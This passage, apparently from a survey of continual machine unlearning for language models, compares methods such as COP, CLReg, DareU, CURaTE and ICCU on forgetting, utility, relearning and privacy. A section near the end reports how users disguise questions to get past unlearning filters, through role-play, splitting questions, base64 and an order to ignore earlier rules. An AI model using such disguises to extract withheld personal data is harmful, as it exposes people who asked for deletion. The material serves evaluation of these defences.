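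These figures leave out computing time. To choose the layers, FIT needs one forward pass through the model per layer, plus one for the original loss, so 33 passes for a model with 32 layers. A training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so choosing the layers takes about as much as 11 training steps on the same text. That is little for a PCH item of 100 tokens, but for a request the size of the MUSE news set, with 800,000 tokens, FIT would process about 26 million tokens before it began to unlearn.

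The loss test could require much more computation. For every chunk that resembles the history, the algorithm as Xu and colleagues write it recalculates the loss on the whole request without that chunk. If a request of 800,000 tokens were divided into 100-token chunks and a quarter of them resembled earlier requests, this would mean 2,000 passes over nearly the whole text, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Calculating the loss only on the post that contains the chunk would avoid most of this computation. The problem doesn't arise in PCH, where each request is a single short item.

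The computation per request hardly increases as requests accumulate, because only the comparison with stored embeddings grows, and that is fast. FIT clearly beats ALKN on memory and on final PCH scores, so it meets the second demand as Xu and colleagues define it. Compared with O3, the method that needs the fewest resources for updates, FIT uses more memory but produces a model that needs fewer resources to run.

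### Does the removed knowledge stay removed?

Xu and colleagues tested recovery on Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning the unlearned models on retained text, unrelated text and a mixture of the two. Forget Degree fell for every method in all three tests, so the fine-tuning partly undid FIT's deletions too, but FIT kept the highest score each time. When they compressed the models to four bits per weight, most of the other methods lost much of their Forget Degree, while FIT's stayed high.

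The choice of layers may partly explain the second result. Quantization rounds the weights, which can undo small changes. If FIT confines a change to a quarter of the weights instead of spreading it over all of them, each changed weight moves about twice as far on average for the same total length, and is more likely to round to a different value. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

FIT's relearning tests are mild because none of them uses deleted text. In the earlier tests on Yi-6B, a small amount of deleted text restored far more of the unlearned knowledge than the same amount of other text. Someone who had saved a few of Bob's public posts could therefore be a much greater threat than the attackers in FIT's tests. A suitable test would be to fine-tune FIT's model on half of the deleted items and ask it about the other half.

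Forget Degree is also a poor measure of recovery because it doesn't show the direction of the error. If FIT had made the model forget too much, relearning could bring its answers closer to the retain model's and raise the score even as knowledge returned. Reporting the forget score before and after fine-tuning would avoid this, particularly alongside the scores of a retain model given the same training. On the published evidence, FIT resists accidental recovery better than competing methods do. This is most of what a forum needs if it keeps its model's weights private, but the evidence offers no assurance to a developer who releases the weights.

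## Can an add-on make single-shot methods safe to repeat?

FIT chooses among existing single-shot methods, but its updates can still disturb earlier deletions. Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP) is an add-on that takes the update from a method such as NPO or SimNPO and removes the part that would change how the model processes text it has already unlearned. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues introduced it in October 2026 in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*.

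They treat each finished deletion as settled. A later update that makes a departed member's posts more likely partly undoes her deletion, while one that makes them even less likely causes the model to forget more than necessary and may reduce its utility. COP therefore tries to keep the forget loss for each earlier request at the value it had when that request ended.

### How an update can leave old deletions alone

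A linear layer multiplies an input x by its weights W. For a single token, the gradient of any loss with respect to W is

G = δxᵀ,

where δ lists how much the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. Every row of G is a multiple of x, so a gradient step changes the layer's response only to inputs that overlap with x.

Suppose a later request changes the weights by ΔW. The layer's output for an old input x_old then changes by ΔW·x_old, and to first order this layer's contribution to the change in the old forget loss is the average of

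δ_oldᵀ(ΔW·x_old)

over the old tokens. If ΔW·x_old is zero for all of them, so is the average. The forum can therefore protect an old deletion without keeping the posts or their gradients. It needs only the directions of the inputs that the posts produced.

COP stores these directions as the columns of a matrix V, each with length one and at right angles to the others. Before every step, it replaces the gradient with

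G̃ = G(I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by VVᵀ picks out the part of G that lies along the stored directions, and the formula subtracts that part.

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and suppose that an old post produced the input (0.6, 0.8). Then

VVᵀ = [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and I − VVᵀ = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36],

with a semicolon between the rows. A new request produces the input (1, 0) with δ = 2, so G = (2, 0). At a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step changes the weights by (−0.2, 0), which lowers the output by 0.2 for the new input and by 0.12 for the old one. With COP, G̃ is (1.28, −0.96) and the weights change by (−0.128, 0.096). The output for the old input now changes by −0.128 × 0.6 + 0.096 × 0.8 = 0, while the output for the new input still falls by 0.128, or 64 per cent of the original effect.

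The more a new input overlaps with old ones, the less of the step remains. If the new input were (0.8, 0.6), only about 8 per cent of the effect would remain. This helps with shared phrases such as "preheat the oven", which would no longer become less likely with every deletion. But a member's address could remain in the model if it produced almost the same inputs as an address that the model had already unlearned.

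After each request, COP runs the forget set through the model once more and collects the inputs to every linear layer. It subtracts the part that V already covers, then adds to V the directions that account for most of the remainder, up to a cap of 256 per layer in the main tests.

The projection comes from *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021), which used it to teach a network new tasks without harming its performance on old ones. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) uses projection within a single request to protect the retain set, but this doesn't protect earlier deletions. COP projects the whole gradient, including the part from the retain term, because ordinary retain training could otherwise bring deleted text back.

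### The exact-persistence theorem

Belieni and colleagues prove that under three conditions, the protection is exact. Let z be an example from request i, θᵢ the weights just after that request, and θₖ the weights after any later one. Then

f(z; θₖ) = f(z; θᵢ),

where f is the model's output. The size and number of the later steps make no difference.

First, the projection must apply to the final change in the weights, after the optimiser has processed the gradient. Second, every trainable weight must belong to a projected linear layer, so embeddings, biases and normalisation weights stay frozen. Third, V must contain every input that z produces at every layer.

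The proof follows z through the network. Its tokens are the same before and after the later requests, so the first linear layer receives the same inputs. Later updates have not changed that layer's outputs for these inputs. Operations without trainable weights also return the same results for the same inputs. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that the model's final output is unchanged. Under the theorem, COP therefore preserves the single-shot method's result, even if that method only hid the knowledge or forgot too much.

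The experiments don't fully meet any of the three conditions. In them, the gradient is projected and then passed to AdamW, which rescales each entry separately, as Adam does in ALKN. In the example, AdamW would turn (1.28, −0.96) into roughly (1, −1) on its first step, and the output for the old input would rise by 0.02. Without COP it would have fallen by 0.06, so COP still prevents most of the change, but the remaining errors can add up. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, though at the settings used the total shrinkage is at most 0.005 per cent over five TOFU requests.

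Embeddings and normalisation weights also remained trainable. The third condition fails because COP compresses the inputs, keeping at most 256 new directions per layer for 40 question-and-answer pairs that contain a few thousand tokens. Paraphrases of a deleted text produce different inputs, which V covers only to the extent that they resemble the original inputs. Low-precision arithmetic also rounds the updated weights, so even a correctly projected update has a small effect on old inputs.

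### How soon the protected directions run out

If a layer takes d inputs and V holds r directions, later requests can use only the other d − r. COP never removes a direction, so after k requests

r ≤ min(d, k · r_max),

where r_max is the cap on new directions per request. Most linear layers in Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller of the two models tested, take 2,048 inputs, and most in Llama-3.2-3B take 3,072. The table shows how many requests would fill such a layer if each one reached the cap.

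| Cap per request | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 192 |
| 64 | 32 | 48 |
| 256 | 8 | 12 |

A stream of 300 requests, as in FIT's tests, would leave the smaller model only about six new directions per request. A lower cap makes the space last longer but weakens the protection. In the tests on Llama-3.2-1B, final utility was higher with a higher cap for all four unlearning methods, while forgetting hardly changed.

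A request can add fewer directions than the cap allows, but overlap between requests reduces the number less than one might expect, because COP measures coverage against the remainder that V doesn't yet contain. Even when that remainder is tiny, COP adds directions until it has covered 90 to 99 per cent of it or reached the cap.

Once a layer is full, the projected gradient is zero and training can no longer change that layer. The forum might not notice, because utility would stay high while new members' posts remained in the model. The forum would have to test every new deletion, and perhaps retrain the model periodically to start again with an empty V.

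The stored directions also take up space. If every layer of Llama-3.2-1B reached the cap of 256 directions in each of five requests, V would contain about 420 million numbers, a third as many as the model has weights. V would also hold some information about the people who left. It would be difficult to read their posts from V, but anyone who obtained it could check whether a given text fits the stored directions unusually well.

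### What COP achieved over five requests

Belieni and colleagues tested COP with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know". All four methods included ordinary retain training. On TOFU, each request removed two invented authors. On RWKU, each request removed four real people whom the model knew from pretraining.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B after the fifth request. Forget ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, and token match is PCH's token accuracy, measured on the answers.

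| Method | TOFU forget ROUGE | TOFU token match | TOFU utility | RWKU forget ROUGE | RWKU utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.667 | 0.72 | 0.497 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.224 | 0.02 | 0.366 |
| with COP | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.566 | 0.15 | 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.456 | 0.12 | 0.603 |
| with COP | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.571 | 0.04 | 0.605 |
| SimNPO | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.554 | 0.13 | 0.620 |
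| with COP | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.600 | 0.15 | 0.720 |
| IDK | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.559 |
| with COP | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.477 | 0.04 | 0.569 |
| O3 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.639 | 0.03 | 0.062 |
| ALKN | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

Utility on RWKU can exceed the original model's because the retain training uses the same questions that the utility test includes.

COP does nothing during the first request, when V is still empty, so any difference at that point between a method's results with and without COP must come from other settings. On TOFU, gradient ascent, SimNPO and IDK each had almost the same utility with and without COP after the first request, so these comparisons are fair. Gradient ascent's utility then fell from 0.641 to 0.224 without COP, but only to 0.566 with it. NPO is harder to judge because, on RWKU, its forget ROUGE after the first request was already 0.28 without COP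 and 0.04 with it, and COP can't have caused that stronger forgetting.

The tables include no retain model. As a rough guide, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget ROUGE of 0.38 for a Llama 2 retain model on TOFU. By that standard, gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO each forgot roughly the right amount when combined with COP, while gradient ascent alone forgot far too much.

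COP slows the loss of utility but does not stop it. On TOFU, utility declined most slowly for SimNPO with COP, from 0.614 after the first request to 0.600 after the fifth. If it kept falling at the same percentage rate, about 71 per cent of the utility left after the fifth request would remain after another 60 requests, and 18 per cent after another 300.

COP is designed to keep the first deletion unchanged, but the forget scores combine all requests so far, so they don't show whether it does. It is also unclear why utility improves. The directions in V carry features that many texts share, so blocking them protects retained knowledge as well as old deletions. A test that blocked the same number of directions from unrelated text would help to separate these two effects.

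The results for O3 and ALKN are much worse than in their own papers. On TOFU, O3 kept almost all of its utility, but its answers about the deleted authors still had a ROUGE score of 0.57 after four requests. Its high token match is weaker evidence that it failed to forget, because a model trained to refuse may still continue a correct answer once the test supplies the beginning. On RWKU, O3 forgot well but lost most of its utility. Its detectors used the settings chosen for TOFU, which may have made them react to questions about people the model should remember.

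In the COP study's test on TOFU, ALKN reduced the model's utility to 0.436 after one request and 0.084 after two. In Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own test, the model kept 87 per cent of its utility over five requests, each twice as large. The COP study tried 12 combinations of settings for ALKN, so either the right combination wasn't among them or ALKN doesn't transfer well from Phi-1.5 to newer models.

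### Does COP prevent recovery?

Belieni and colleagues ran no relearning or extraction attacks and used a single random seed. The theorem does not protect against fine-tuning without the projection, or against quantization, which changes weights in every direction.

Projection could help with accidental relearning, though. The condition ΔW·x = 0 doesn't depend on the loss, so the forum could also project the updates when it fine-tunes its model on new posts. This would largely protect old deletions from the forum's own training, but it would also make new material harder to learn.

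COP might also make later deletions more durable. Xiao and colleagues found that relearning mostly reverses changes along dominant directions, and that removing those directions from the gradient made the deleted knowledge harder to recover. From the second request onwards, COP removes the dominant directions of earlier forget sets, which probably overlap with those of the new one. A relearning test after the fifth request would show whether this makes deletions more durable.

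### Separating forgotten texts from retained ones

Contrastive regularisation (CLReg) is another add-on, but it changes the loss instead of projecting the gradient. Tang and Khanna (2026) observe in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* that unlearning does more damage when the model represents forgotten and retained texts similarly, so they add a loss term that moves the two sets of representations apart.

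Let a be the model's representation of a forgotten text, p that of a paraphrase of it, and n that of a retained text. One version of the added loss is

L_CL = −2τ · log σ((cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)) / τ),

averaged over many retained texts, where the constant τ controls how quickly the push fades. Minimising it moves a towards its paraphrase and away from the retained texts. When no paraphrases are available, CLReg uses two randomly altered representations of the same text.

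In one experiment, Tang and Khanna first trained a model with only the retain loss and CLReg, then removed CLReg and ran ordinary SimNPO. The combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total number of passes through the data. So the separation itself seems to make the later unlearning easier.

They also ran SimNPO on the four successive news requests in MUSE. The forget score below measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour towards the retain model's, with a maximum of 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the added loss.

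| Measure and method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, CLReg with λ = 1 | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Retained knowledge, CLReg with λ = 0.3 | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| Forget score, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forget score, CLReg with λ = 1 | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

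Between the first and fourth requests, SimNPO lost 37.1 per cent of its retained knowledge without CLReg and 3.0 per cent with it. But with CLReg the forget score fell throughout, so the deletions became less complete while the model stayed useful. The overall scores after four requests were close, at 0.460 without CLReg and 0.489 with it. SimNPO alone may also have forgotten too much, which its perfect forget score would not show because the score is capped at 1 even if forgetting goes beyond the retain model's level.

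The run with λ = 0.3 looked as good as plain SimNPO at first but had collapsed by the third request, so testing a single request can miss this failure. A forum would therefore need the stronger setting, which made answers worse in single-request tests on TOFU. At λ = 1, a classifier's average probability that an answer about the forgotten authors was clean text fell from 0.87 to 0.59, and many answers repeated the same few words. CLReg also added 34 to 49 per cent to the running time of most methods.

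Tang and Khanna tested relearning after a single request by fine-tuning models on a tenth of the forget set. They scored recovery from 0 to 1, averaged over the fine-tuning. CLReg lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.23 for SimNPO and from 0.38 to 0.13 for gradient ascent with retain training. It made no useful difference for NPO models, which hardly recovered with or without it. They conclude that CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. They didn't repeat the test after the four-request stream.

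### Forgetting-MarI: removing only what the deleted text added

A new objective could also make repeated unlearning safer without an add-on. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces one meant to remove only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set. If two newspapers report the same event and the model has to unlearn only one of the articles, it should lose that article's wording but keep the facts that both contain.

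Their loss compares the model's average next-word predictions on retained texts, p_r, with its average predictions on retained and forgotten texts together, p_d:

L_MarI = JSD(p_d, p_r),

where JSD is the bounded divergence that JensUn also uses. Another term keeps the predictions on retained texts close to the original model's. The loss reaches zero when the forgotten texts no longer shift the average, so this method has a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

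Xu, Ni and colleagues prove that a small loss limits what a detector can learn from the model's confidence. They compare the model's average loss on a forgotten text given the text's own preceding words with its loss on the same text given the preceding words of a retained text. The gap between the two is at most

(2√2 / (γ(1 − α))) · √L_MarI,

where α is the retained share of the data and γ is the lowest probability that any word of the forgotten text receives in either case. If γ is 0.001 and α is 0.5, keeping the gap below 0.1 requires a loss below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the guarantee is very weak in practice. A retain model would usually fail this standard as well, since any competent language model predicts a sentence better from its own beginning than from an unrelated one.

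They also offer a more stable version that averages the predictions over all positions in the texts. This version mainly compares how often the model predicts each word overall, so a model could match those frequencies and still have a passage memorized.

The results over three requests are better than the theory might suggest. GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million weights, unlearned sentences about Hermione, then Snape, then Ron from a Harry Potter book. Its accuracy at predicting the next word in the Hermione sentences was 16.2 per cent after the first request and 13.4 per cent after the third, so the later requests did not undo the first deletion. Accuracy on retained sentences stayed at about 60 per cent.

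With Forgetting-MarI, perplexity on general text, where lower is better, rose from 29.5 after the first request to 38.5 after the third. Almost all of the increase came with the last request, which may be an early sign of trouble. Perplexity rose far more with gradient ascent, reaching 61,550 with ordinary retain training and 34 billion with a KL term. Forgetting-MarI was also the most stable method on Llama-3.2-1B with a book published after the model's release. These experiments covered utility, repeated deletion and detection, but not relearning.

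### DareU: rewarding answers that nobody can trace

DareU, introduced by Lu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for the text it writes. The forum would first train a small classifier to predict which member's posts an answer draws on. The main model then answers questions about the departing member's posts and receives a higher reward when the classifier is less likely to attribute the answer to her. A separate term keeps the main model's behaviour on retained data close to the original.

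Unlike gradient ascent, this objective doesn't favour a broken model. For one question about an invented author, the classifier gave the original model's correct answer an attribution score of 0.9998, a retain model's sensible but wrong answer 0.006, and a string of repeated words 0.28. Lower scores are better under DareU, so it would favour the sensible wrong answer, whereas minimising the probability of the correct answer would favour the repeated words.

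When DareU removed a tenth of TOFU from Llama 2 all at once, forget ROUGE averaged 0.41 over three random seeds, close to the retain model's 0.38. The score on retained authors was 0.80, below the retain model's 0.92. Over five rounds of 80 examples each, forgetting stayed near the retain model's level and performance on retained data held up reasonably well, though Lu and colleagues report these results only as curves. In a relearning test after a single unlearning run, the model treated with DareU relearned the deleted answers more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the retain model learned them.

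The classifier would be awkward for a forum with thousands of members, because it has to learn to recognise each of them and the forum would need to update it as people joined. But DareU tolerates the classifier's errors well. When Lu and colleagues added noise that cut the classifier's accuracy from 88 to 49 per cent, DareU's overall score fell only from 0.82 to 0.77.

Computing time is a more serious objection. On TOFU, DareU took 471 seconds, compared with 137 for NPO and 1,224 for repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. A forum whose posts entered the model only through fine-tuning might prefer to repeat that stage, which took 2.6 times as long as DareU but removes the forget set's influence from it exactly. DareU's speed advantage would grow with the amount of retained data, because repeating the fine-tuning means training on all of it again.

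Combining these methods may work better than choosing one of them. Forgetting-MarI and DareU both update the model through gradient steps, so COP could project their updates as well. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) offers some support for combining methods, though in image generation. It reports that a model could no longer produce meaningful pictures after unlearning 12 concepts, traces this collapse to parameter drift, and finds that its add-on brings further gains when combined with others. For language models, the combination would still have to pass a test with more than five requests and a relearning attack at the end.

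## What is gained and lost by leaving the model's weights unchanged?

COP, CLReg and the newer objectives edit the model, so every request risks damaging it. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and control which questions the model answers. O3 and TFR-Net freeze the weights but still train or adjust something for each request. CURaTE and ICCU train nothing when a request arrives. They add an entry to a list and refuse questions that match an entry.

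### CURaTE: checking each question against a list

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) puts a sentence embedder in front of the language model. Like SimCSE in FIT, the embedder turns a text into a list of numbers, here 768. When a member asks the forum to delete something, the forum embeds the text and stores the numbers, and the request takes effect at once. From then on, the program embeds each question and finds the stored entry with the highest cosine, as FIT does for new chunks. If that cosine reaches a threshold, the user gets one of 229 stock refusals, such as "I don't know". Otherwise the model answers as usual.

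An ordinary embedder would do this badly, because it puts "Where does Bob live?" close to "Where does Bob buy his flour?". Bae and colleagues therefore train theirs before deployment, starting from 6,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine. For each one, a language model writes a paraphrase and a "hard negative", a question that looks similar but has a different answer. It also writes a hard negative for the paraphrase, which makes 18,000 pairs in all. With d = 1 − cosine, the loss for a pair is

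½ · d² if the two questions mean the same, and ½ · max(0, 0.5 − d)² if they don't.

A pair of questions with a cosine of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.001 if it is a paraphrase and 0.10 if it is a hard negative, so training pushes similar-looking questions that aren't paraphrases apart until their cosine falls to 0.5. When Bae and colleagues used randomly chosen questions as the negatives instead, the embedder identified 99.8 per cent of the questions it should refuse, but 42 per cent of its refusals were wrong.

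The training uses neither a forget set nor a retain set, so the same embedder can be used for every later request. Bae and colleagues tested it on RETURN, a benchmark of questions about real people with Wikipedia pages. Three people asked for deletion at each of ten stages, each with ten facts to forget and ten to keep. Two shorter series of requests used TOFU's invented authors and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat falsehoods. All the test questions about deleted material were paraphrases of the stored ones.

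The table shows scores before and after the final stage, for Qwen3-1.7B on RETURN and Llama 2 on the other two. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, except for the last TruthfulQA figure, which is accuracy.

| Questions | RETURN | TOFU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.61 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.04 | – |
| Retained, from the same source | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.97 → 0.96 | – |
| Similar in form to deleted ones | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.59 |
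| About other people or subjects | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.83 → 0.81 |

By the tenth stage on RETURN, Qwen scored zero on every measure after unlearning with NPO or with gradient ascent, whether or not retain training was added. CURaTE hardly affected answers about other people, but it lowered scores on questions close to the deleted ones. On RETURN, its score for retained facts about the same people matched the base model's at the first stage and was about five per cent below it at the last. On TruthfulQA, the gap on similar-looking questions widened from 12 to 15 per cent over three stages.

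Across these benchmarks and a fourth, ScienceQA, 10 per cent of CURaTE's refusals at the final stage were wrong, and it failed to refuse 7 per cent of the questions about deleted material. Those figures use a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, chosen for each benchmark. With a single threshold of 0.8, the results were somewhat lower, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall ranged from 0.80 on ScienceQA to 0.96 on TOFU.

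CURaTE also checks only the question. A request for a short story about a baker could still lead the model to write out Bob's address, and CURaTE would not detect it.

### ICCU: requests as readable rules

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) stores rules instead of individual questions. It sorts the texts in an unlearning request into clusters of similar meaning and has a language model describe each cluster in a sentence, for example that the user's request is about a certain author's family. It keeps each cluster's description and centre, and discards the original texts.

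A new question then goes through two checks. The first measures the question's distance from the nearest cluster centre and lets it through if it is far away. If the question is close, a language model reads the rules of the three nearest clusters and decides whether the question matches one. On MMLU, the distance check alone wrongly refused 5.0 per cent of questions and the rule check alone 27.4 per cent. Together they wrongly refused 3.1 per cent, and they caught at least 93 per cent of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

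The order of requests can't matter, because the list is the union of all the rules. The cut-off distance doesn't depend on order either, because ICCU calculates one for each request, wide enough to include 95 per cent of its texts, and uses the largest. One request with very varied texts can therefore loosen the first check for everybody. The result also depends on which members' texts the forum processes together, since that affects the clusters.

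Pan and Wang tested whether rules interfere with one another by making 20 requests in sequence, each to delete five TOFU authors. By the end the list held 400 rules. The refusal rate for each earlier request had shifted by at most two percentage points, so later rules did not undo earlier ones. The rate of wrong refusals on questions about 100 retained authors rose from 2 per cent to 5 per cent by the twelfth request and then stayed at about that level.

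ICCU still refused over 90 per cent of questions about deleted authors when the questions were translated into six other languages. In Chinese, however, it also refused about 30 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

ICCU can run as a separate filter or in a single call, where the rules go in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each question). In the single-call version for TOFU, the prompt tells the model to judge whether a rule applies and also to answer "as if no rules existed". If a rule applies, the program then replaces the answer with a refusal. So the model still writes out Bob's address every time somebody asks for it, and the forum has to keep the discarded text out of its logs.

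### GRUN: one gated addition per request

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, also freeze the weights but do train something for each request. Their method, GRUN, changes the model's internal representation h of the last token in a question, at three of the later layers:

h′ = h + c · Σ gⱼ(h) · φⱼ(h).

For request j, the gate gⱼ is close to 1 when the question concerns the deleted material and close to 0 otherwise. φⱼ is the change that suppresses the answer. Ren and colleagues train each pair of gate and change separately, with an existing objective such as NPO, and add the results together. Each pair adds less than 0.05 per cent to the model's size.

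In a stream of six TOFU requests, GRUN forgot about as well as ordinary fine-tuning and kept much more utility. After a single request, neither rewording the questions nor quantizing the model brought the answers back. But the constant c shrinks as requests accumulate, so every new request weakens the earlier additions a little, and six requests are too few to show whether this weakening matters.

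### How they do on versatility and utility

CURaTE and ICCU need no gradients, so a forum could use them even with a model that it rents through another company's interface and can't edit. They also carry over to the next model, whereas edits to the weights have to be repeated after every replacement. But they can block only what can be recognized from the question, so they can't remove a general skill that the model learned from members' posts. GRUN comes closer to the versatility that FIT aims for, because it accepts several single-shot objectives unchanged.

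All three methods avoid the accumulating weight damage that ruins single-shot methods. They lose utility by wrongly refusing requests, which is easier to repair than weight damage because the forum can delete the faulty entry and restore the original behaviour.

The comparisons with rival methods need some caution. O3's final score on retained authors, with Llama 2 on TOFU, was 0.09 in Bae and colleagues' tests and 0.86 in Pan and Wang's. The two studies divided the authors differently, but such a large gap suggests that the results depend heavily on the settings. Bae and colleagues also found that O3 forgot ScienceQA questions well in their original wording but poorly when they were reworded, a weakness that tests using only the original wording would miss.

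### What would happen with thousands of requests?

Bae and colleagues expect real systems to receive thousands or millions of deletion requests, and say that their ten stages don't show how CURaTE would perform with that many. They did measure speed and size for longer lists.

Neither processing time nor storage is a serious obstacle. CURaTE processed each RETURN stage in 0.04 seconds, compared with 249 seconds for NPO and 328 for O3, and added 0.01 seconds to each question. Each stored entry takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million would take about 3 gigabytes. Compressing the entries to a twentieth of their size lowered the harmonic mean of precision and recall only from 0.914 to 0.901.

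Searching 200,000 entries took about 5 milliseconds. With a million entries, an exact search took 623 milliseconds and an approximate one took 115, but the approximate search found only about 79 per cent of the ten closest entries. That may be good enough for a search engine, but here a missed entry can mean giving an answer that the forum had promised to withhold. Bae and colleagues didn't measure how many refusals the faster search would miss.

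ICCU's delay should also grow slowly as the list of rules gets longer, because the model reads only three of them. On TOFU, questions about deleted authors took about 85 milliseconds to check, and most others took less than 10.

Wrong refusals are the harder problem. CURaTE refuses a question if any entry matches it, so false alarms add up as entries are added, as they do with O3's detectors. Suppose that 300 members leave and the forum stores 500 sentences for each, making 150,000 entries. If the entries' errors were independent, keeping the chance of wrongly refusing an unrelated question below one per cent would require each entry to match no more than about one such question in 15 million. Entries on the same subject will often wrongly match the same questions, so wrong refusals increase more slowly than this calculation implies, but nobody has measured the rate at this scale.

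When few questions concern deleted material, even a low error rate can produce far more wrong refusals than correct ones. Suppose that one question in 1,000 concerns a departed member and that ICCU wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the rest, as it did at the end of the 20-request stream. The forum would turn away about 50 legitimate questions for every one it correctly refused. A stricter match would reduce the wrong refusals but let more deleted material through.

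### Hosted and published models

When the forum runs the model on its own servers, every question has to pass the filter. Users can't fine-tune or quantize the model, so the recovery methods that defeat many weight edits are not available to them. The forum itself can fine-tune or compress the model freely, because the list sits outside it. (GRUN's gates read the model's internal representations, so heavy fine-tuning could upset them.)

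Users of a hosted model can still try to disguise their questions. Bae and colleagues tested three disguises on the final stage of RETURN. At a threshold of 0.8, CURaTE caught 78 per cent of questions that told the model to play a character, but only 41 per cent of questions split into several pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96 and over 65 per cent, but also caused more wrong refusals. The main RETURN results used a threshold of 0.9, which would catch no more of these attacks than 0.8, and possibly far fewer. The third disguise, base64, a code that writes text as a string of letters and digits, mostly got past the embedder.

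ICCU refused at least 94 per cent of questions about deleted authors when the user added a role-play story or an order to ignore all earlier rules. However, Pan and Wang used common attacks that were not designed to get past the distance check. An ordinary conversation might get past it by accident. If a user asks about Bob's bread and then writes "And where does he live?", the second message doesn't contain his name, so the forum would have to check the whole conversation.

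If the forum publishes the weights, CURaTE and ICCU offer no protection. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter and ask for Bob's address. Even a poor weight edit would force that person to fine-tune the model before getting the address. The forum could publish GRUN's additions with the model, but they are small separate parts that a user could remove. All three methods are therefore not robust when the weights are public.

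Businesses that run a licensed copy on their own servers fall in between. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) suggests that a provider who retrains a model should pass the new version to its users and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. A provider could similarly require customers to keep a filter on and its list current, but it would have to trust every customer to comply, and each would receive a copy of the list.

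### Does keeping a list defeat the request?

When a member asks the forum to erase her posts, the forum adds her to a list, which she may not expect. The list gathers in one place the material that people most wanted removed. Someone who stole CURaTE's embeddings could test guesses against them, as with the directions that COP stores. CURaTE's training may make such guessing more precise, because it teaches the embedder to separate sentences that differ in one important detail. Pan and Wang state that nobody can recover the original texts from ICCU's rules and cluster centres, but a rule precise enough to protect Bob will probably have to name him.

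The filter can also give information away. An outsider could try different questions to learn which facts Bob had asked the forum to hide. If the model refuses to discuss his divorce but answers questions about his sourdough, the refusal strongly suggests that he got divorced.

The argument for a list is that respecting a person's wishes often requires some record. In its 2024 guidance, CNIL itself recommended a "black list" of people who object to having their data collected from websites. Without one, the next collection would pick up the same data. CNIL also warns that organisations can't use the need to let people exercise their rights to justify overly intrusive methods, and says they need not keep identifying data solely for that purpose.

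For filtering a model's output, the authority now recommends general rules that prevent the model from producing personal data over lists of people who exercised their rights, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. For example, the forum could refuse to give out any private person's home address. Such a rule needs no list and also protects people who never made a request. It would not help a member who wants her recipes removed, since the forum can hardly refuse all questions about recipes.

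A list is therefore defensible if it contains as little as possible. The benchmark requests used to test CURaTE are questions, and storing "Where does Bob live?" reveals much less than storing his address. But the address is still in the model's unchanged weights, so the list limits the harm without erasing the address.

### Does refusal count as unlearning?

Bae and colleagues say a method can count as unlearning without changing the model's weights. They distinguish "parametric" unlearning, which changes the weights, from a broader "behavioural" kind, which aims to stop the system from giving out the information, promptly and without losing anything else. Someone whose address is circulating probably cares more about how soon the system stops revealing it than about what happens inside the model. A method that needs hours of training leaves the address exposed in the meantime.

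Supporters of leaving the weights unchanged can also argue that many weight edits only hide knowledge. Ren and colleagues found direct signs of this in models that had unlearned TOFU authors through NPO or gradient ascent with retain training. The models represented questions about those authors quite differently from questions about authors they had never seen, although the representations had been similar before unlearning. The models also answered an ordinary question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, less well when it was combined with one about an unlearned author. They had apparently learned to recognise the unlearned material and suppress their answers when it appeared.

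Others argue that unlearning means removing the influence of data, which a filter does not do. Xu and colleagues write in their survey that "refusal alone does not establish removal", and Yoon and colleagues would call it suppression. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats removal and suppression as different goals and notes that a person's deletion request may have nothing to do with what the model says.

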